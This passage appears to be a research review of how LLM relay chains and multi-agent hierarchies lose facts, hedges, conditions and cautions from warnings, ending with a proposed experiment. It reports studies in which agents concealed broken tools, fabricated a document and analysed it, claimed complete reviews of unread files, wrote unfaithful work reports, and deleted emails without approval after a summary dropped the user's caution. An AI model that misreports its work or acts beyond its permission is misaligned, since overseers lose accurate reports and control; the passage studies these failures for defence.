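In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), Perez, Léger and colleagues ran chains with six models from three companies, using tasks suited to summarising, creative writing and dialogue. According to *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), a study of models that rewrite computer programs, they found that a text's toxicity, positivity and difficulty moved towards equilibrium values as the models rewrote it.

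Researchers call such a value an attractor. The calculation for the nuclear and food chains also had an attractor, but its level depended on the people in the chain. In a chain of identical models, the level depends on the model and the instruction.

In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), models rewrote sentences 50 times. When the researchers removed randomness from word choice, the text usually reached a fixed wording, or a short loop of near-identical wordings, after a few steps. These wordings and loops differed between models, so an experiment on one model gives limited evidence about the wording another would reach.

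### A hundred relays of a news story

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed texts through chains of 100 copies of Google's Gemini 3 Flash and repeated each chain 100 times. They told each copy that the information came from an AI agent and instructed it to share the important parts with the next copy.

The first text was an invented news article of 195 words about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. Ghafouri and Ferrara tracked 26 facts in it, and an average of 8.8, or 34 percent, survived. Nearly all the losses came in the first 20 relays, after which the text hardly changed. By the end it had about 50 words.

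The name of the city survived in every chain, and the cost of the project usually did too. Half of the remaining hedges, such as the statement that the budget was "likely to increase", disappeared at each of the early relays. Quotations, percentages and people's claims also disappeared quickly.

This pattern is bad for warnings, such as the one in the article from a councilman who had voted against the plan. He called the timeline unrealistic, expected the budget to grow, and pointed to an earlier parks project that went 40 percent over budget. His warning consisted almost entirely of a claim, a hedge, a quotation and a percentage, the kinds of detail that survived worst. Ghafouri and Ferrara did not score the warning separately, but it probably disappeared from most of the chains while the announcement it concerned survived.

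After the hundredth relay, the researchers asked the model to share the information with a human reader. The number of facts stayed the same because the model could not recover what earlier copies had left out.

### Strong and weak claims end up sounding alike

To test how certainty changes, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten short texts on artificial sweeteners and weight. All made the same factual claims, but the most cautious called them speculative and the most assertive called them a "mathematical fact". Another model rated each version's assertiveness from 0 to 10.

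The original texts scored between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 relays all ten were close to 4.4, and the range had shrunk from 4.8 points to 0.6. The cautious texts had become more confident, ending at about 4.3 on average, while the assertive ones had become more cautious, ending at about 4.5.

The pull towards 4.4 was about equally strong in both directions. The largest fall, 2.6 points, was about 93 percent of the distance from 7.2 to 4.4, and the largest rise, 1.78 points, was about 89 percent of the distance from 2.4 to 4.4. Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that the model penalises overconfidence more than excessive caution, because the most assertive texts moved further, but those texts also started further from 4.4.

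Hedges vanished from the library article, while confident texts became more cautious. Both would happen if the model simply removed words that express how sure the writer is, because a claim sounds firmer without "perhaps" and weaker without "undeniably".

If the same thing happens to hazard messages, a proven danger and a suspected one would sound about equally certain by the end of a chain. As with the two springs, the listener would not know which danger to deal with first.

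Other systems drop information about uncertainty even when the chain is short. *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) tested a system in which one model interviews a sender, another extracts the information and a third answers the recipient's questions. The system presented stated facts, inferences and uncertain claims with equal confidence. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem in models that search the web for answers. The next model receives a polished answer with no indication that the evidence behind it was weak.

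### Balance

A third text presented three views of how organisations should handle personal data. One emphasised the benefits of wider access, one the risks, and one the effect on public trust. After 100 relays, an average of only 0.91 of the three views remained. All the originals said that every approach involved trade-offs, but only 59 percent of the final texts did.

The count may exaggerate the loss. Ghafouri and Ferrara counted a view as present only if the text contained at least two keywords associated with it, so they could have missed views that the model expressed in other words. Still, the final texts tended to list principles or factors instead of reporting what different people thought, as the original had.

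Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that the model did not take sides, because the average rating of how strongly the texts advocated a position rose only from 1.04 to 1.88 on a five-point scale. But the final ratings had a standard deviation of 1.46. Since no text could score below 1, a minority must have scored far above the average, and a person who received one of those texts would not have found it neutral.

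Another experiment bears more directly on the balance between warnings and reassurances because its text contained four competing arguments about whether a university should host a controversial speaker. Ghafouri and Ferrara listed eight ideas in each argument and counted how many remained after the model relayed the text. The argument that violence might break out kept 29 percent of its ideas, the argument for free speech 27 percent, and the argument about the university's reputation 15 percent. The reputation argument kept 38 percent when the model relayed it by itself.

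Arguments that people usually find persuasive tended to survive better, both here and in a text about housing. Arguments for and against the proposals survived about equally well. The model kept the argument about danger, but it kept a persuasive argument on the other side nearly as well. In the triclosan chains, by contrast, the reassuring side disappeared faster.

### Emotion survives the relays better than the last rewrite

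Ghafouri and Ferrara also wrote five social media posts about a person who leaves a job and moves to a new city. The facts were the same, but the tone ranged from flat to ecstatic. Another model rated each post's intensity from 1 to 7. After 100 relays, the two most intense posts had lost 3.1 and 3.6 points, while the middle one had lost 0.9.

A second set of posts covered the same events, with each post expressing a different one of five emotions. A model then judged which of the five best described the relayed version.

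| Original emotion | Still the main emotion after 100 relays | After one rewrite for a human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

Anxiety, the emotion closest to what a warning expresses, lasted through 100 relays between models and then mostly disappeared when the model wrote for a person. More than half of the anxious posts became hopeful. Ghafouri and Ferrara think the mention of a human reader led the model to treat a positive tone as helpful.

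This is plausible, but the two instructions differed in other ways. The relay instruction asked for the important parts, while the final one asked the model to share the information "in one version". Ghafouri and Ferrara also used the final instruction only at the end of a chain. Testing it on the original posts could have shown whether anxiety is always this easy to lose or whether 100 relays had weakened it first. The judging model also had to pick one of the five emotions, so a text with only a trace of anxiety could still count as anxious.

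Other research supports the idea that models tend to be cheerful with people. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) found that conversations written by models were more positive than human ones, though the difference was smaller for models that reason before they answer. On one of the two sets of conversations, OpenAI's o3 did not differ detectably from people.

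Models don't always tone down emotion, however. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), models that revised people's essays added both positive and negative emotional language, while human editors changed the emotional language very little. Models may remove emotional words when they have to shorten a text but add some when they have to improve it.

### A calmer message can still be more negative

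The results of the ChatGPT and Gemini experiments seem to conflict, but they are compatible because the experiments measured different things. Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted which events survived, and found that ChatGPT, the earlier model, favoured bad news and threats. Ghafouri and Ferrara rated how emotional the text sounded, and found that Gemini muted strong feelings. The differences in models and instructions could also explain the results.

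In an invented example, a worker writes about a gas leak: "Get out NOW if you smell it!!! It killed two people in minutes. The engineers say they've fixed the pipe." A model might rewrite this as "The gas caused two deaths within minutes. Evacuation is advised if an odour is present." The new version keeps both warnings but drops the reassurance, so the message signal rises from 0.67 to 1. It also sounds much less urgent. A researcher would therefore report amplification if they scored the signal, but attenuation if they scored emotional intensity.

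The anxious posts, however, stayed anxious through the relays, while the ecstatic ones lost their intensity, perhaps because the anxious posts described fears and physical symptoms of worry, which a summary can report as information. Much of the ecstasy was in capital letters and exclamation marks. If this explanation is right, a statement such as "residents are afraid to sleep at home" might survive a model chain better than a frightened tone.

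None of these chains began with a warning about a hazard. The sweetener texts come closest, but they describe a possible benefit, and the anxious posts are about changing jobs. Models may handle a warning about a gas leak differently. *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* (2026) offers some evidence from a single step, in which three models turned health data into summaries for patients. Requiring the models to stick to the supplied evidence made them convey uncertainty more accurately, but it had smaller and less consistent effects on how urgent the summaries sounded and how much they left out. An instruction that helps models preserve a warning's level of certainty may therefore do less to preserve its urgency.

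### More credible, less informative

Ghafouri and Ferrara recruited about 200 readers for each kind of text to find out how relayed texts affect people. Some read the original, and others read a version that had gone through 100 relays and the final rewrite.

Readers of the original library article answered 81 percent of four factual questions correctly, compared with 42 percent for readers of the relayed version. Readers of the relayed version did well on the cost of the project (78 percent) and the level of public support (88 percent), but almost none knew how many jobs it would create or who had opposed it, evidently because the text no longer included those facts. On the two facts that remained, they did about as well as readers of the original did overall.

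Readers did notice that something was missing. They rated the relayed article 2.9 for sufficiency on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.5 for the original. People may suspect that a shortened news story leaves something out because it is so short.

With the sweetener texts, by contrast, readers rated the relayed versions as more credible whether the original was cautious (a rise from 3.8 to 4.4) or assertive (from 3.4 to 4.3). They also thought the relayed versions expressed a more appropriate degree of confidence, although they could not check this against the evidence. Their willingness to share the cautious text rose by one point, but their willingness to use sweeteners did not rise.

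The original texts were easy to improve on, because Ghafouri and Ferrara had written them to be unusually cautious or unusually assertive, and either style can put readers off. The experiment shows that people find moderate prose more credible than awkward prose, but they might not find a relayed text more credible than a well-written original.

Readers found relayed posts less genuine and felt less connected to the writer. This could matter if people judge how serious a danger is partly by whether the person warning them sounds frightened. Ghafouri and Ferrara did not ask readers how dangerous anything was, so it remains unknown how relaying by a model affects people's perception of risk.

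### How much comes from the instruction

Each copy of Gemini was told to share the important parts, so its omissions are unsurprising. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a critique of experiments that use models to simulate society, tested the effect of such instructions by repeating an earlier telephone game. The test passed 20 texts through chains of 15 copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, with 100 chains for each of three instructions. It measured how similar in meaning each message was to the original.

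The instruction in the earlier study was to pass the message on "as accurately as possible". When the critics removed those words, the messages drifted from the original faster, by about 0.011 per relay on a scale with a maximum of 1, or roughly 0.15 over the whole chain. Chains with an instruction to be as inaccurate as possible did not differ significantly from chains with no instruction about accuracy (p = 0.079), though this doesn't prove that the two were alike.

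A similarity score can also miss important changes to a warning. "The water is safe to drink" and "the water is not safe to drink" differ by only one word, so a chain that swapped one for the other might still score well.

The same critique also reports that six recent models, when shown the instructions from studies of how information and misinformation spread, correctly identified the studies' purpose about 73 percent of the time. This is a problem because a model that recognises a telephone game may distort the message simply because its training text associates such games with distortion.

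A capable model loses almost nothing when it is instead told to pass on the complete message. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) wrote briefs of 12 facts each about software changes, emergencies and deliveries. The briefs included deadlines and prohibitions, which are closer to practical warnings than library budgets are. After six relays, the model DeepSeek-V4-flash had kept at least 97 percent of the facts in all five formats that Zeng tried, from free prose to labelled lists. When Zeng also asked it to keep every number, name and code exact, it kept everything.

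A much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, kept between 61 and 82 percent of the facts, depending on the format. It did best in ordinary prose when told to be exact. Using a fixed set of labelled fields slowed its later losses, but it lost about a fifth of the facts when it first put them into that form.

Accurate relays also preserve mistakes. Zeng replaced a person's name with a wrong one after the third relay in the small model's chains, and in 83 to 100 percent of those chains the wrong name remained after the sixth. The true name survived about equally often in chains without the error. Nothing else in the brief could have revealed the mistake, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would catch a contradiction, such as a "harmless" chemical that had put three people in hospital.

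The instruction can't account for the whole gap between Zeng's 97 percent and Ghafouri and Ferrara's 34 percent, because the models, texts and chain lengths also differed. Instructions can also affect emphasis when the facts stay the same. *JANUS* (2026) gave models identical facts with either a neutral goal or an institution's goal. In an example chosen to show strong distortion, the institutional version shifted towards benefits and ways to reduce the harm. Another pair of versions were almost the same.

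### People and models side by side

None of the experiments above gave the same hazard message to both a chain of people and a chain of models, so comparing the two means using results from different texts and tasks.

| | Chains of people | Chains of models | Not yet tested here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Most disappear within ten positions | 34% left after 100 relays when told to share the important parts; at least 97% after six when told to share everything | The same hazard text in both kinds of chain |
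| Certainty | Not scored in the hazard chains | Cautious and assertive texts both move to about 4.4 out of 10 | Whether "may cause cancer" and "causes cancer" converge |
| Balance | Signal rose for triclosan and nuclear energy, but not flu vaccination | Early ChatGPT favoured bad events; Gemini dropped viewpoints without a consistent tilt for or against | The message signal of a relayed warning |
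| Emotion | Risk perception measured, but not the emotional intensity of the messages | Intense posts became calmer; anxiety lasted until the rewrite for a human | Whether readers feel less at risk |

People seem to lose facts faster than Gemini does. In the mapped triclosan chain, a tenth of the first speaker's facts reached the end, while Gemini kept a third of its facts through 100 relays. But each copy of Gemini could see the previous message, and the volunteers spoke from memory. Volunteers would presumably lose much less if they had the previous speaker's transcript.

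The clearest contrast is that the triclosan chains drifted to different subjects, while the Gemini chains tended to keep the same kinds of facts and settle at the same level of certainty. This is partly due to the design, because every link in a Gemini chain was the same model with the same instruction, whereas each person in a triclosan chain brought different opinions and experience. Mixing models may bring back some of the variety, but *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) found that translation chains often distorted a text more when they included more models or languages.

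A public health agency could use this predictability to test a draft warning about a chemical before publishing it. The agency can put the draft through the same model 100 times and see which facts disappear, although it can't test in advance how thousands of people will talk about the chemical. If the dose that causes harm is gone after two relays, the agency can rewrite the warning and test it again. The test would be only as good as the agency's guess about which models will relay the warning and what instructions they will have.

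## AI agents relaying warnings in a hierarchy

Many AI systems now divide work among agents, which are language models that can use tools such as a web browser or a code editor. A manager agent splits a job among subagents and combines their results. It may report to another manager, and the top manager reports to a person. The subagents often see little of the whole job. In the system that *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tested, each subagent saw only the manager's messages and shared files, and every request started a new conversation.

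A subagent in a hierarchy of AI agents is in much the same position as a person in a diffusion chain. Manager agents also tend to summarise. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, describes two methods of combining subagents' reports, both of which rely on a model's summary. The survey found no method that explicitly tracked how uncertain each subagent was.

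Each study below tests part of this process. Predicting what happens to a warning across several layers requires combining these studies with the chain experiments, and applying each prediction to AI requires an assumption.

In a hypothetical case, a company is moving its customer records to a new database, and a subagent reports: "3% chance of data loss if the migration runs before the backup completes; based on two test runs." Three managers relay this warning in turn, the last of them to the person who decides.

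The condition is the most useful part of this warning, because it is how the person knows to wait for the backup. The evidence also matters, because two test runs without data loss can't establish a figure of 3 percent. The true chance of loss could still be as high as 78 percent, since a migration that risky would get through two runs safely about one time in 20 ($0.22^2 \approx 0.05$). A careful reader would therefore ask where the 3 percent came from.

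### Numbers and conditions disappear first

The first prediction is that a warning loses its numbers and conditions before its conclusion. This is based on the library article that Gemini relayed, which lost most of its evidence before its main facts. Ghafouri and Ferrara estimated that percentages, hedges and other fragile details had half-lives of one to three relays. If "3%" behaves like those percentages, the chance that it is still in the warning after three managers have relayed it is between one in eight ($0.5^3$) and one in two.

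| Writer | Message |
|---|---|
| Subagent | "3% chance of data loss if the migration runs before the backup completes; based on two test runs." |
| First manager | "Small risk of data loss if the migration runs before the backup. Limited testing." |
| Second manager | "Some risk of data loss during the migration." |
| Third manager, to the person | "The migration carries a risk of data loss." |

The last message is true, but it no longer mentions the backup. The person might cancel a migration that only needed to wait an hour, or go ahead, reasoning that every migration carries some risk. The message signal would not show this change, because it is 1 for every version.

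The prediction assumes that managers summarise a warning the way Gemini summarised a news article. They might not, because a condition that determines what people should do is more obviously important than a percentage in a story about libraries. The prediction would be wrong if managers kept the percentage and the condition about as often as the words "data loss".

AI agents can also add information to a message when they relay it. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) passed claims through chains of five agents. The available evidence neither supported nor contradicted these claims. They tested five small models, using the same model for every agent in a chain. By the end, 63 percent of the claims still had their original meaning, 15 percent had gained new information and 11 percent contradicted the original. Cao and Dou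 had asked the agents for a "concise verified summary" although the agents had no way to verify anything, which may have encouraged them to sound more certain or to correct the claim. Still, a warning could reach a person with an invented cause added or its meaning reversed.

Leaving out the uncertainty behind a message affects what the next agent does. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* reports that every model in its experiments was less overconfident when the message it received included a signal of uncertainty.

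### Severity moves towards the model's default

After Gemini repeatedly rewrote cautious and assertive texts, both kinds scored close to 4.4 out of 10 for assertiveness. If relaying affects severity in the same way, grave warnings will sound milder and trivial ones more serious.

Suppose people rate the data-loss warning 9 out of 10 for severity. Another subagent's warning, that a button is slightly off-centre on old phones, gets a 1. If the default is 4.4 and each manager closes 30 percent of the gap, then after three managers the ratings are

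$$4.4 + 4.6 \times 0.7^3 \approx 6.0 \qquad 4.4 - 3.4 \times 0.7^3 \approx 3.2.$$

The person might read that the migration carries "a notable risk" and the button "a minor to moderate risk". If the company looks only at warnings rated 7 or higher, it will miss the data loss.

The 30 percent figure is invented, and three managers might have a much smaller effect. Ghafouri and Ferrara scored the texts only at every tenth relay, so their results don't show how far the first three relays moved them. Even after 100 relays, some of the original order remained. A randomly chosen text from the originally more assertive half would score higher than one from the more cautious half about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

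Severity may change differently from certainty as agents relay warnings. The early ChatGPT model preserved threats much better than other statements, so a manager might report the data loss and leave out the button, giving the person a better idea of what matters. Researchers could test the prediction by asking people to rate the severity of the original and relayed warnings without knowing which was which. The prediction would fail if the ratings for grave and trivial warnings remained as far apart as before. If the ratings converged, and did so at the same level for chains of different models, the instruction would be a more likely cause than the model.

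### Agents leave out their own failures

Software managers tended to report that their projects were in better shape than they were, and people in the mum-effect experiments held back bad news even from strangers. An agent has no salary or reputation to protect, so the prediction that it will under-report its failures depends on the assumption that training and instructions that reward apparent success have a similar effect. This prediction has the most direct evidence.

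Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks that they could not complete as asked. When the tool for reading a file was broken, the agents failed to mention it in 62.5 percent of cases on average, ranging from 27.5 percent for GPT-4.1 to 97.5 percent for Kimi K2. Other tasks required the agents to download a document, which they had no means of doing. Some agents wrote a document themselves, saved it under the requested name and analysed it as if it were real.

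Newer models have similar problems when nothing is broken. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, for example in a security audit. Each set was short enough for every model to handle at once, and the prompt asked the agents to explain what their review had covered. In 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. In 80.4 percent of those runs, its report claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap, so about 55 percent of all runs ended in a misleading report.

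Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file. A manager that receives no warning about a migration may assume the migration is safe, even though the subagent never opened the backup script.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 percent. If a manager combined three such reports and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one contained such a claim would be 75 percent. In one case, an agent reported that its fix ensured a database's tables would exist, but its code had discarded every command to create them. The user found out only after restarting the server.

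An agent can also mislead a reader without writing anything false. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Owen and Bye of the research group Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of computing time each to invent a better way to train AI. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. Claude Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up mentioned them only in passing. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up did not mention its own repeats. Both write-ups described the models' methods in detail without making clear that the methods had little effect, were not new, or both. A manager agent that checks a write-up's statements against the records can miss omissions like these.

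Explicit pressure can lead an agent to give a misleading report. In one case in *DecepEval* (2026), an agent concealed that the code was unmodified when its instructions warned of a penalty for reporting this honestly. Under neutral instructions, the agent truthfully reported that it had not delivered the work. One case doesn't show how often this happens, and Smyth and colleagues found misleading reports without applying any pressure.

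These studies are about agents' own work, so they may not apply to hazards someone else created. If the subagent in the invented case had written the migration itself, it might report "Migration tested successfully in two runs." The first manager would write "Migration tested", the second "Migration ready", and the third would tell the person that everything was in order. No manager would have removed a warning, because the subagent never sent one. The prediction would fail if agents disclosed a flaw in their own work as often as the same flaw in another agent's, or if rewarding accurate reports instead of success made no difference.

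Managers may also fail to act on the warnings they do receive. Research & Development World, a trade publication, describes an agent that declared its research project complete with seven hours left before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the project again. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic acknowledging that its model Opus 5 can pass subagents' claims to users without verifying them.

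### Cautions on the way down

Suppose the person does learn about the backup and replies, "Don't run the migration until the backup completes. After that, go ahead." The third manager might pass this on as "Don't run the migration until the backup is done", the second as "Don't run the migration" and the first as "The migration is on hold". The subagent then leaves the job undone because a qualified caution has become a flat rule. Alternatively, the second manager might write "Prepare the migration for tonight" and the first "Run the migration tonight", which loses the caution.

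The best evidence for the second outcome comes from a single agent summarising its own conversation. A model can handle only a limited amount of text, so when a conversation gets too long, the system replaces it with a summary. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user said so. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before the summary, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without approval afterwards.

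The summary kept the caution in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those 25 (8 percent) and in 28 of the other 75 (37 percent). So losing the caution made a deletion more likely, but the agent still did no harm during the test in most of the sessions where the caution was lost. Repeating the caution after the summary reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13.

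In a larger set of tests, summaries kept 17 percent of such standing instructions on average. The prediction about hierarchies depends on managers losing cautions in the same way when they brief subagents. A manager's brief may be safer because it usually covers less material. When the conversations were a tenth as long, the best summaries of one kind of conversation kept about 90 percent of the cautions.

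*AppSci-Bench* reports that in 29 of 292 projects (9.9 percent) with real hand-offs, the manager agent had a required detail but never passed it to the subagent that needed it. Among projects that involved compliance reviews, those with this omission scored an average of 0.18, compared with 0.44 for the rest. The missing details were names of data fields, though, and a manager might relay a warning about data loss more reliably.

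There is less evidence that conditional instructions lose their conditions and become flat rules. Wang and colleagues found that labelling an instruction as an important constraint helped it survive, raising retention from 9 to 22 percent with one summarising system. Flat bans may benefit from the label more than qualified cautions if people are more likely to call them important, but the researchers didn't compare instructions with and without conditions. The prediction that conditions get dropped would be wrong if "don't run the migration" and "until the backup completes" both usually survived, and the second survived whenever the first did. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) raises the worse possibility that an agent may read a prohibition as an instruction to do what it prohibits.

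### Copies of one model

In the triclosan simulation, a group of equally worried people turned a neutral message into an alarming one because each of them changed it in the same direction. Copies of one model may do the same. If three managers in a row each lower a warning's severity by half a point, every warning loses 1.5 points. With different models, some might raise the severity while others lower it, and some of the changes would cancel out.

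In the flu chains, like-minded people did not become more extreme, which is a reason to doubt the prediction. But those people mostly ignored the messages they received, whereas a manager agent has to work from its subagents' reports. The prediction therefore assumes that copies of a model build on one another's messages and shift them in a consistent direction.

Shared bias also weakens agreement as evidence. Suppose five subagents check the migration and all call it safe. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8, their reports are worth only about

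$$\frac{5}{1 + 4 \times 0.8} \approx 1.2$$

independent reports. Adding a supervisor may not help much, because, as *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) points out, a supervisor built on the same model can inherit the biases of the agents it checks.

Mixing models can make other problems worse. Cao and Dou also ran a chain of five different models, in which only 31 percent of claims kept their meaning, about half the average for chains of one model. Most of the loss occurred at the fourth agent, where the share of claims that kept their meaning fell from 79 to 42 percent. Because the models always came in the same order, the fourth model may have been bad at the task, or it may have received text that was already hard to preserve. A mixed chain could distort more warnings without consistently making them milder or more severe. The prediction about shared bias would be wrong if the errors of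 copies of one model were no more similar than those of different models of similar ability.

### Attaching the original warning

Attaching the subagent's original warning to every message could restore any details lost in relaying. In the nuclear chains, giving people the original articles greatly reduced distortion, but their messages were still more negative than those of the first writers. If agents behave similarly, the original warning would restore the facts but might not correct the overall judgement.

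In the invented case, the third manager would receive the original warning along with the second manager's summary: "Some risk during the migration. The team recommends going ahead." The third manager might write: "There is a 3% chance of data loss if the migration runs before the backup completes. Overall, the team recommends going ahead tonight." This message restores the number and the condition, but its recommendation still comes from a summary that left them out. The example assumes that an agent gives weight to the latest conclusion even when it also has the evidence.

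Cao and Dou's results support the first half of the prediction. When agents passed on each claim with a record of its source, its evidence and whether anything supported it, about 96 percent of claims kept their meaning in the mixed chain and 97 percent in the single-model chains. But the record was also a form with a separate field for the claim, which may have led agents to copy the claim instead of rewriting it. The researchers didn't separate the effect of the form from the effect of the information in it.

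*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) found that models can have trouble using messages even when they contain everything the models need. The second half of the prediction would be wrong if managers who had both the original and the summaries made the same recommendations as managers who had only the original.

### When agents copy, use forms and check

The strongest objection to all these comparisons is that agents, unlike people in a diffusion chain, can copy a sentence exactly, pass on a number in its own field and reopen the file a claim came from. The capable model in Zeng's experiment lost almost nothing over six relays when told to pass everything on. An engineer could therefore argue that the predictions above apply only to badly designed systems.

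The objection holds for systems that use these abilities, but many use them only under certain conditions. Agents copy reliably when the instruction asks for a complete message and there is room for it. A manager with 50 long reports can't forward them all without passing the burden of reading them to the next manager. *LProp* (2026) describes this trade-off for uncertainty. A full account of the uncertainty adds work to every later step, while a single confidence score leaves out the alternatives an agent would need in order to reconsider.

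Structured fields preserve the kinds of information their designers chose to include. Wang and colleagues used a small model to collect users' cautions in a separate list and attach it to each summary, which preserved more than 90 percent of the cautions. A form with fields for probability, condition and evidence should likewise preserve the migration warning if agents fill them in correctly.

But a form can also encourage agents to hide a failure. In some of Guo and colleagues' tasks, the agents had to answer in a fixed format, such as choosing one of several options. When the researchers removed this requirement for three models, the average share of cases in which an agent failed to report the problem fell from 90 to about 58 percent. An agent that must choose A, B or C has no obvious place to write that it couldn't open the file. A warning form therefore needs a field for what the agent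 did not check. Explicitly telling agents to report problems and not to guess also reduced the average share of unreported problems, from 75 to 35 percent in the tasks where the researchers tried this.

Some rules designed to prevent overconfidence could weaken warnings. *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (2026) proposes a system that grades evidence as verified, supported, plausible or speculative. Agents can lower a grade but never raise it, so no conclusion can rank above its weakest premise. This restriction is sensible for a claim that a migration is safe. But if an agent warns that the migration is dangerous, a manager can downgrade the warning from "supported" to "speculative", and the next manager can't restore the grade without new evidence.

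Agents can reopen sources only if they have access to them, and a polished summary may give them no reason to look. Measuring uncertainty could help. Knowlton, Guha and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems*, found that a hierarchy gave more reliable results when it used estimates of its agents' uncertainty to coordinate them. Routine checks could also help. Yang and colleagues built a program that compares an agent's report with the record of its work. It distinguished faithful from unfaithful reports with a macro-F1 score of 93 percent (a measure that balances missed errors against false alarms). A company could run such a check on every report, but it would not find a hazard that the subagent never investigated.

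### A test with planted hazards

Researchers could test the predictions by building 200 small software projects with one hazard in each. Half the hazards would be grave and half trivial, and each would occur at a known rate under a known condition. For example, a migration might lose data three times in 100 if it runs before the backup completes. Because the researchers would know the true risk, they could tell whether a relayed warning had become less accurate as well as whether it had changed.

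A subagent would send a warning up through three managers, giving the outcome, probability, condition and evidence. The third manager would recommend going ahead, waiting or cancelling, and a person would decide. The instruction would then go back down to a new subagent, which would carry it out on a disposable copy of the project. Every warning would go through the hierarchy in five ways.

| Version | What the managers receive | What it tests |
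|---|---|---|
| Summary | The previous summary, with an instruction to pass on the important points | Which details disappear, and whether severity converges |
| Exact copy | The previous message, with an instruction to repeat it word for word | Whether agents copy reliably |
| Form | Fields for outcome, probability, condition, evidence and anything unchecked | Whether fields protect the details |
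| Summary and original | The previous summary and the subagent's warning | Whether the original corrects the recommendation |
| Original only | The subagent's warning | What managers recommend without earlier summaries |

Coders who don't know which version each message came from would check which of the four parts survived, and other people would rate each message's severity. To test for shared bias, the researchers would run the summary version with copies of each model and with mixtures of models, varying the order of the models in the mixtures so that none always came fourth.

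Studying failures to report requires a separate trial, because the researchers supply the warning in the main one. In the separate trial, each subagent would test a project and write its own report. Half the subagents would have written the faulty code themselves, and the other half would check identical code written by another agent. In the instructions, the researchers would tell some subagents that they will be scored on finished projects and others that they will be scored on accurate reports.

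The number of different warnings matters more than the number of runs. Suppose the condition survives in 50 percent of cases with one method and 35 percent with another. For an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference with two separate groups, each group would need about

$$\frac{2 \times 0.425 \times 0.575 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.15^2} \approx 170$$

warnings. Sending all 200 through every version would also let the researchers compare the results in pairs.

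Finally, the researchers could give some of the same warnings to chains of three people. Half the chains would work from memory, as the triclosan volunteers did, and half would be able to see the previous message while they wrote. If people who can see the message drop the same details as the agents, forgetting can't explain the loss in either group, and summarising becomes the more likely cause.
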